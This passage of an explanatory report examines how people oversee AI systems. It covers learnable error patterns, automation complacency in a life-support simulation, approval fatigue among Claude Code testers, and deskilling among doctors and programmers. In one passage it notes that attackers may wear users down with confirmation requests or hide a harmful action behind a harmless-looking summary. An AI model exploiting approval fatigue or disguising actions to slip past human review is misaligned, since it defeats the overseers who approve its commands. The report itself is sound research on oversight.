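A newer experiment casts some doubt on how much this affects people's use of AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on further diagrams, where they would earn 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents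 after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But errors on easy diagrams lowered bids barely more than errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25, a difference that could be due to chance).

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. A calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but people don't find it confusing. In their experiment, both error patterns were about equally easy to notice. The result contradicts Dreyfuss and Raux less than it may seem to, because participants' stated expectations of AI did fall more after errors on easy diagrams, and the average bid doesn't show whether participants had learned which diagrams the tool would get wrong.

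### Error boundaries that people can learn

How well operators learn a system's error boundary depends on both the operators and the boundary. Bansal and colleagues varied the boundary in the Marvin game, where workers gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They hired 25 workers for each version and found that people did better when the rule behind Marvin's errors was simple, when the errors followed it consistently, and when the objects had few features.

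Even a simple rule can take a long time to learn. The worker who at first distrusted the AI only on small red circles later learned to distrust it on small blue ones, but then accepted a wrong answer about a small red circle again, as though the new lesson had replaced the old one. She took about 45 rounds to learn to distrust it on all small circles, even though the rule involved only two of the objects' three features and she saw the correct answer after every decision.

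Extra features and longer rules make Marvin's pattern of failures much harder to learn because they increase the number of possible rules. If each feature has two values, such as red or blue, an object with three features allows 12 rules of the "small and circle" kind, and an object with ten features allows 180. If Marvin fails on either of two such combinations, say red squares and small circles, the number of possible pairs of rules rises from 66 with three features to 16,110 with ten. Nobody checks thousands of rules one by one, but each mistake is compatible with many more of them, so it rules out less.

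How consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule also mattered. In some versions, Marvin was wrong on only 85 or 70 percent of the objects that fitted the rule and always right on those that didn't. Workers found this harder than a strict rule but still improved. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85 percent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 percent of those that didn't, and the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half throughout.

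The payments may explain part of that failure. When Marvin was always right outside the rule, accepting his answer there gained 4 cents. When he was right 85% of the time, it gained only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so workers who stopped accepting his answers gave up very little. Still, operators face the same problem when they cannot see what causes a system's errors, like the nurse whose screen does not show the age of a laboratory result.

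### Where current models fail

The error boundaries of today's language models are complex and hard to see. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model attempted every question six times.

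On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four variants in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure the five averaged 85.8 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4 percent. Small differences in single-try accuracy become much larger on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole groups.

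A person who fails one of these questions probably has trouble with that kind of question and will fail others like it. This is barely true of the models. On average, Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8 percent chance of answering a question correctly four times out of four. If its failures on the four variants in each group were independent, it would pass all four variants in 77.4 percent of the groups (0.938⁴). It did so in 80.5 percent. Among the top 12 models, between 61 and 85 percent of the groups with any failure had only one variant that the model failed.

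Yet the failures followed a pattern. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models answered it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but gave only 11 wrong answers on the other three variants combined. The researchers had checked that all four followed the same logic. Something in that variant evidently makes it harder for language models, but people don't see it as harder. An operator who had watched a model solve the other three would have had good reason to trust it on the fourth.

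Asking the same question again only partly helps. About half of the shortfall on whole groups came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right. Comparing repeated answers could expose errors on the questions it sometimes gets right. But when the model fails every time, the operator might see the same wrong count of mugs six times and become more confident in it.

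Broad categories are a better guide. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or miscounting objects. People were most accurate on visual questions (84 percent) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones (76 percent), while the models scored 83 percent on visual questions and 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following ones. Across 19 finer categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. An operator who assumes that what is hard for people is hard for these models will check their reasoning and trust their reading of images, though checking how they read images would catch more errors.

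The exam probably exaggerates the contrast. It includes only questions that at least one of a panel of models had failed. Since models rarely fail at logic, the logic questions may have had to be trickier to qualify, which would make them harder for people too. The questions are also less trivial than the exam's name suggests. On the final set of original questions, individual people were right 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the best models.

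People and machines sometimes make similar errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing a single word in everyday reasoning problems caused similar mistakes in people and language models. On problems like these, operators may be able to predict what the model will get wrong from what they find tricky themselves. But they are then also likely to make the same mistake, and so fail to notice the model's.

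### Trading accuracy for predictability

Since people learn some error boundaries much more easily than others, developers could build systems with errors that are easier to predict. When two models are equally accurate, developers can choose the one with more regular errors without losing accuracy. Bansal and colleagues go further and argue that a small loss of accuracy will often be worthwhile because the people who use the system will make better decisions. They did not test this, but an example shows how it could work.

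Suppose that system A, which reads medical forms, gets 96 out of 100 right and scatters its four errors with no visible pattern. System B gets only 94 right, but five of its six errors are on handwritten forms, which make up ten of the hundred. An operator who knows this can read those ten herself, leaving one error among the other 90. If each correct acceptance gains one point and overriding costs nothing, the results per hundred forms are:

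| Loss from accepting a wrong output | A, accepting everything | B, overriding handwritten forms | B, accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 92 | 88 | 88 |
| 4 points | 80 | 85 | 70 |
| 20 points | 16 | 69 | −26 |

System B is the better choice once the harm from an error exceeds about 2.3 times the gain from a success, provided the operator has learned the pattern. If she hasn't, B is worse at every level of stakes, especially the highest. The trivia players studied by Kelly and colleagues had not learned their AI partner's strong and weak topics after 16 rounds of accurate feedback, so a developer can't assume that operators will learn the pattern. Handwriting is an unusually easy pattern to learn because the operator can see it and someone can describe it to her in one sentence. Even then, a system update may change the pattern.

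Predictable errors are also less useful if the operator can't correct them. A system that fails exactly where people fail would be the easiest to predict, but Anthis and colleagues point out that a tool resembling its user may add little to what the user can already do. In the experiment with blue and green problems, the AI was valuable because it solved 66 percent of the problems that most people got wrong. If it had matched people's success rates of 78 and 23 percent, participants would have known what to expect from it but gained no extra correct answers by using it.

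Concentrated errors also raise a question of fairness. If a diagnostic system's errors fall mainly on one recognisable group of patients, their doctors know when to double-check, but those patients depend entirely on the doctors doing so. Scattered errors spread the risk more evenly, even if they cause more harm in total.

Developers may not always have to choose between accuracy and predictable errors. Dreyfuss and Raux recommend making models more dependable on tasks that people find easy, which would raise accuracy and bring the errors closer to where users expect them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra was both the most accurate model on single tries and the most consistent. Where the two goals conflict, giving up some accuracy makes most sense for a specialised system whose operator checks every output, can see the pattern in its errors and can do the difficult cases herself.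 It makes much less sense for a general chatbot, whose users may ask about car seats one day and tax the next, and so see too few answers of any one kind to learn where it fails.

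## How long runs of success weaken checking

An operator who has learned where an AI system fails still has to keep looking for failures, though most checks of a good system find none. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two feedback loops that could determine how much people check. In the first, each correct output raises the operator's trust, which leads the operator to put less effort into checking. Because the system is usually right, skipping checks saves time and does no visible harm, so the operator skips more. In the second loop, a failure lowers trust and the operator starts checking again.

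Manzey and colleagues expected one failure to have a much stronger effect than one success. But a reliable system rarely fails, so the first loop could run for months without interruption. Researchers call the likely result complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants.

### A simulated life-support system

Manzey and colleagues looked for these loops with AutoCAMS 2.0, a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until a valve or sensor fails and a red alarm comes on. The operator then must work out which of nine faults has occurred and order the right repair. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

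An automated aid offers a diagnosis of each fault. To check it, the operator clicks on tank levels, flow readings and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. For the hardest faults, the operator must also adjust the system and watch how it responds. The software logs every click, so the experimenters could compare the information each person viewed with the information needed to check the diagnosis.

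In the first experiment, 56 engineering students spent a day learning to diagnose the faults themselves, and all passed a test. The next day, 14 worked unaided and 42 used one of three versions of the aid. One version gave only a diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated also carried them out once the student agreed. The experimenters told these 42 students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. Over two hours, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

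Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid (43 percent) followed its wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. The differences between the three versions of the aid were within the range of chance. Until then, the aid had raised the share of correct diagnoses from about 85 percent to nearly 100. Morey and colleagues found the same pattern in nurses.

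According to the click records, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error had spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it had spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had kept up the routine of checking but had stopped thinking about what they saw.

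### Three ways to follow a wrong diagnosis

The second experiment tested this suspicion on 88 other students, who all used the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, which was wrong. The student then had to say which readings they had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and their answers and click records suggested that they had made this mistake in three ways.

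Six of the 11 had not opened all the necessary readings. One had opened them all and could report that they contradicted the aid, but had followed the aid anyway and couldn't give a clear reason, which psychologists call discounting contrary evidence. The other four had opened every necessary reading but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right, but it had been much lower.

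Some of those four students may have read the screen correctly and then misremembered it to fit their decision, and four people are very few. But only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had gaps in their memory of the readings, so the questions were not simply too hard. The short viewing times in the first experiment also suggest that people can look without taking in what they see.

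Employers often use records of clicks to judge whether their staff check an AI system. A hospital, for example, might log whether a doctor opened the original scan before accepting the software's answer. Records like these would show a complete check by the four students who looked at the readings without taking them in, and by the student who ignored the contradiction.

### One early failure mattered more than a long run

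The second experiment also varied what students saw before the final failure. Half saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. The table shows how many of the 22 students in each group followed that final diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **No earlier failure** | 6 (27%) | 3 (14%) |
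| **Failure at the start** | 0 | 2 (9%) |

Overall, 20 percent of the students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 5 percent of those who had. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though it is based on only 11 errors. The length of the successful run had no significant effect, and among students with no earlier failure, those with the longer run made fewer errors.

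Both loops appeared in students' reported trust. In the group that saw 20 correct diagnoses and no early failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then fell sharply when the aid failed. An early failure lowered trust at once, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The second loop also appeared in students' behaviour. Those who had seen an early failure opened 97 percent of the necessary readings during the long session, compared with 92 percent for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust recovered.

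The first loop affected behaviour much less. Neither group opened significantly fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on. Students in the first experiment also kept opening about 94 percent of them. They cut back only on readings that were useful but not essential, which was a sensible way to save effort.

These experiments show that people check more after a failure, but not that they check less after a run of successes. Two hours may have been too short for such a decline to appear. Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects usually develop over months or years at work, and students who have just practised checking for a day are likely to keep it up for an afternoon.

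### Approving dangerous commands

A much larger test in 2026 did find that people missed more as they went on. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user to approve each command before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about approvals. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

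The decline fits the first loop, but it has other possible causes. Testers may have got tired. Those who read each request carefully may also have got through fewer, leaving a larger share of careless testers in the group that handled over 50. The testers also had none of their own files at stake. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to let an automatic check replace most of these requests, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

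Even at the start of the session, though, about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command, so a long run of harmless requests within the session can't explain those approvals. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving requests from other software, and others may not have recognised the danger. In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of AI agents. Approval fatigue occurs when users get so used to confirmation requests that they stop reading them. The document also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers who wear users down with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

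### What a clean record proves

Operators who check less after a long run of success are drawing a conclusion from the system's record, and how much that record proves depends on its length. If a system makes errors at a rate *e*, the chance that it gets *n* cases in a row right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *e*. For a long record, the answer is very close to

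*e* = 3/*n*.

After 300 clean cases, an error rate of 3/300, or 1 percent, is still possible. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To rule out an error rate of one in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 clean cases, which takes 150 working days at 20 cases a day.

This "rule of three" assumes that the operator would have noticed any error. If the operator carefully checked only one case in ten, chosen at random, then only 30 of 300 apparently clean cases count as evidence, and an error rate of about 10 percent is still possible. The first feedback loop therefore weakens the evidence it depends on. Operators who check less find fewer errors, so the record looks better even though fewer of its cases have been checked.

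Suppose the system makes one error per 1,000 cases. An operator who handles 20 cases a day encounters an error every 50 working days on average. If the errors are of five equally common kinds, each kind appears about once every 250 working days, or roughly once a working year.

These are averages, and the gaps vary a great deal. In 250 working days, an operator has about a 37 percent chance of never meeting a particular kind of error, and only about a 10 percent chance of meeting all five kinds. Most operators will therefore finish their first year without having seen all the ways the system regularly fails, even if they notice every error that occurs. They can know about the kinds they haven't seen only if somebody has told them.

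### Limits that drivers forget

Warning operators about a system's limits may not be enough, because people forget warnings that their experience never confirms. The best evidence comes from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to stay a set distance behind the car in front. It can fail to detect a motorcycle or a stopped vehicle, and the driver then has to brake.

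Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC). The drivers read the relevant parts of the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust in the system and skill at using it rose quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving. But limitations they had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of these limitations from time to time.

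Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, also reports an experiment in a driving simulator. Fifty-one people drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway three times in six weeks. One group had read a correct description of the cruise control, another a description that left out its problems, and a third a description of problems that never occurred in the simulator. After using the system, the other two groups came to hold beliefs about it close to those of the correctly informed group.

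Drivers in the thesis could do a visual task while driving, and they did less of it when they expected trouble, so the task served as a measure of their alertness. The correctly informed drivers cut back on the task in situations that the cruise control might not handle, while those who had read the flattering description did so only after the system had failed once. The third group expected problems at first but was already less alert to them by the second drive.

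For the third group, forgetting was the right response, because the problems didn't exist. But drivers can't easily tell an imaginary limitation from a rare one. Even if a problem occurs on one drive in four, a driver has about a 6 percent chance of not encountering it in ten drives. A driver who forgets a warning after ten uneventful drives may therefore be forgetting a fairly common problem, and couldn't distinguish it from a fault that occurs once in a thousand drives.

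A study of new car owners found that confidence can grow faster than knowledge. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) tested 37 people six times during their first six months with adaptive cruise control. Each test had 20 true-or-false questions and three road situations to explain.

| | First test | After 4 weeks | After 24 weeks |
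|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about what the system does | 89.5% | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| Correct answers about its limitations | 57.5% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence in their answers | 70.6% | 79.4% | 84.1% |

Owners' knowledge of the system's limitations improved mostly in the first month, and the improvement over the whole period could have been due to chance. Their confidence kept rising even in months when they learned almost nothing more about where the system fails, and that increase was clearly real. The table doesn't show that owners were overconfident by 18 points, because the two percentages are on different scales. An owner who reported no confidence in any answer would still score 25 percent.

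At the end, Carney and colleagues sorted the owners into four groups by knowledge and confidence. The largest group, 12 people, had low scores and high confidence. Since the first test, their average score had fallen by about 4 points while their confidence had risen by about 18. Sorting people by their final scores partly explains the fall, because anyone who did unusually badly on the last test was put in a low-scoring group. It explains less of the rise in confidence, which was about as large among confident owners with high scores.

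Unlike Beggiato's drivers, Carney's owners did not forget limitations overall, but they also knew less about them at the start. Beggiato's drivers had just read the manual, while the new owners had learned from various sources and initially got little more than half the answers about limitations right. In both studies, people learned the limitations they encountered on the road.

### Do practice and instructions help?

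*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research by Raja Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. It reports both problems in experts as well as beginners, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. Complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they did in the life-support simulation.

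Manzey's own experiments support the part about instructions. In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier paper on the second experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey say they warned every student to cross-check each diagnosis before confirming it. The students had also passed a practical test in finding the faults without help. One in five of those who had not seen the aid fail still followed its wrong diagnosis. The warning may well be why they nearly always opened the readings, but it couldn't make them pay attention.

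Still, what people learn beforehand can make a difference. In the driving simulator, an accurate description made drivers alert to problems they had never experienced, while uninformed drivers became alert to each problem only after meeting it. Carney and colleagues compared their new owners with drivers from an earlier study, whom the researchers had selected and trained to understand the system well. When the car in front changed lanes and revealed a slow motorcycle that the cruise control did not detect, the trained drivers reacted faster than the owners with six months' experience. In two other situations the difference could have been due to chance, and some of the trained drivers' advantage may have come from selection rather than training.

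Students who practised only with correct diagnoses were more easily misled than students who had seen a single failure, which is why Manzey and colleagues recommend exposing people to failures in training. The pessimistic view is best supported for experience in which nothing goes wrong, which is most experience with a reliable system. Instructions seem to help only for a while. An operator who makes a quarter as many errors is still much safer, though the review is right that instructions don't prevent errors entirely.

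### When checking less makes sense

Operators can't check everything, and some of the checks they drop were never worth the time. Let *C* be what a check costs, *e* the chance that the output is wrong, *h* the chance that the check catches the error, and *L* the loss if the error gets through. If false alarms cost nothing, the check is worthwhile when

*e* × *h* × *L* > *C*.

If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a one-minute check that catches 80 percent of errors saves time on average only if an error would waste more than 1 / (0.001 × 0.8) = 1,250 minutes, or about 21 hours, of work. At that rate, checking every output is a poor use of time if someone can fix an error in an afternoon. If one output in 100 is wrong, the check saves time once an error would waste more than about two hours. An operator who has seen 300 clean cases can't rule out the higher rate, so if an error would waste a day's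 work, the record may not be enough to decide whether to keep checking.

An operator with a good sense of when the system is reliable can avoid much of this dilemma by checking selectively. In the earlier example, where the system is right on 99.9 percent of routine cases and half of the unusual ones, a one-minute check of an unusual case saves time on average if an error would waste more than two and a half minutes. The operator can let most routine cases through unchecked and spend the time checking the rest.

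People often skip the checks that take the most effort, though other checks may find fewer errors. In the first life-support experiment, students completed 98 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91 percent for the hardest. Students whose aid was the most automated were the most likely to skip the laborious steps. Skipping them would make sense only if the aid were no more likely to be wrong about hard faults than about simple ones.

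Poor checks also use time inefficiently. If operators catch only 14 percent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, spending one minute checking every output from the system with one error in 1,000 saves time only if an error would waste more than 120 hours. Operators would probably catch more errors in the same time by making fewer checks and giving each one more attention. Claude Code's users appear to divide their attention somewhat like this. They reject 3 percent of requests to approve a single command but 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code and gives the user more to disagree with, though plans may also be wrong, or not what the user wanted, more often.

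New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic usage data described in The Decoder's *ai agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people who have used it for around 750 sessions, the figure is over 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve every step in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

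This is plausible, and it would be a sensible way to work when mistakes are easy to undo. It is a bad way to guard against a command that deletes a database, because the user may step in too late. The figures also don't show whether experienced users catch a larger share of the agent's mistakes, since nobody knows how many mistakes there were. Part of the change may come from settings. Anthropic's report, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that the software asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may have taken a while to switch to the setting they preferred. People who disliked the agent's work are also unlikely to have reached 750 sessions.

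In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users said they supervised AI agents more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One admitted to being "more mindless" when in a rush. The same person could choose to leave the checking to the AI in one situation and stop checking without noticing in another.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether users disagree with an agent less often over time. An employer would have trouble telling from the outside why the rate had fallen. A drop from 10 percent of outputs to 2 percent could mean that users had stopped paying attention, but it could also mean that the agent had improved or that users had learned to give it only the tasks it does well.

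## How losing the underlying skill removes the means of checking

Users may also disagree with an AI system less often because they no longer have their own answer to compare with its output. A pharmacist who expects a dose of 5 milligrams and sees 50 will stop before she knows what went wrong. If she hasn't worked out a dose herself in years, 50 may look as reasonable to her as 5.

Suppose a system that answers yes or no is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases. An operator who works out her own answers is right 90 percent of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. She disagrees with the system on 45 of its 50 errors and on 95 of its correct answers, so about one disagreement in three is a system error, which makes disagreements worth checking. If her accuracy falls to 70 percent, she disagrees with only 35 of the errors and with 285 correct answers, so only about one disagreement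 in nine is a system error.

An operator who finds this out will sensibly start to side with the system. She may then stop working out her own answers, and if she does, she won't notice when the system is at odds with what she would have concluded. She will have no reason to lose confidence in it, because its errors will look the same to her as its correct outputs.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes this problem in industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But manual skills fade without use. An operator who takes over after months of watching may overcorrect and send the process swinging around its target. The operator then can't easily tell whether the readings result from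 a fault in the plant or from clumsy control.

Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations of operators would never have.

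Bainbridge also saw a problem for operators who have lost none of their skill. If a company installs a computer because it makes decisions better and faster than people, nobody can check those decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they seem broadly acceptable, which she called "an impossible task". This is slightly overstated for cases where the operator has time to think. The operator in the example above was less accurate than the system (90 percent against 95), yet she knew the right answer to 45 of its 50 errors. A less accurate operator can still catch the system's mistakes if the two tend to fail on different cases.

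Operators may not notice that they have become worse at checking. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI and cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies on situation awareness, roughly how well people understand what is going on around them. In those studies, people's ratings of their own awareness had very little to do with how aware they were when tested.

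### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of quality, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the live image.

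*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before and after the software's introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

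The study was observational, and the mix of patients changed at the same time as the software was introduced. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower than before. But they did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come for an examination, so they couldn't fully account for the change in patients.

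The detection rate with AI adds to the doubt. It was 25.3 percent, lower than the 28.4 percent the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier, although a randomised trial had found that this software raised detection by about a fifth. The doctors may have become worse even with the software's help, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the difference may be due to chance.

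Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, because rates fell most at the two clinics where they started highest. Clinics that have had a few lucky months tend to do worse afterwards, which could explain the larger falls at those two clinics but is a less convincing explanation for a fall at all four.

Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something after 28 years of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be easier to reverse than losing the ability to recognise a flat adenoma, which would require retraining. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, though these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

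### Attempts to find the effect again

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 critical review, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. The review lists time trends, seasonal variation and changes in patient mix as other possible explanations for that study's result.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

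| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower after AI than before, with a 95 percent interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. The interval for the Polish study runs from 47 to 11 percent lower. A modest decline, between 11 and 24 percent, would fit both studies.

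The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors work without AI again. If so, it has more to do with habits of attention than with lost ability. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told *Nature* that more research was needed to confirm the phenomenon.

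A three-year study at a single centre in Japan also found no decline in examinations without AI, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. It also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were highly experienced.

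*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal that published the Japanese study, suggests a less comforting interpretation of the same data, in which the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. Doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it, and the rate for cancers was more than twice as high. The Japanese researchers matched patients instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But if the letter is right, a doctor's overall detection rate could hold steady while the doctor became worse at noticing what the software had missed.

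The evidence of forgetting is clearer for people who went much longer without practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news article in *Nature*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Losing a skill is more plausible over ten years than over three months, but this small group of accountants can't show how common such losses are.

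### Beginners who never gain the skill

A beginner who starts out with AI may never learn the task. Unlike an expert who has lost the skill, the beginner has no earlier level of performance that would reveal the problem.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment on beginners. Its 52 participants used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

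The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, although four people ran out of time on the second task, all of them in the group without AI.

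The largest gap was on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more errors of their own to fix. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI. Errors that came from misunderstanding Trio were especially useful practice, because fixing them required learning how the library worked.

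Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
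| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33 percent. Those who kept learning had used the AI to understand the code, even if it also wrote the code. Retyping the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference. The lowest scores came from people who had left the checking to the AI, and checking is the skill a human overseer most needs.

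These groups are very small, and nobody assigned people to them. Someone who asks how a library works may already be more curious or a better programmer, and might have scored well anyway. Anthropic says the comparison does not establish cause and effect. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what participants would remember a month later. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is long out of date. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from today's agents, which need less human input.

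Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The participants were new only to Trio. The result is therefore also relevant to experienced staff, who regularly have to learn new tools and may use AI to avoid doing so.

Other studies suggest that it matters whether AI replaces practice or supports it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, and then without it again. Those who had used AI in place of their own reasoning tended to improve less. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and points out that two people can produce the same work with AI even though only one of them has learned anything. Results from contests that forbid AI seem to show which one has learned, but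 an employer who sees only AI-assisted work cannot tell.

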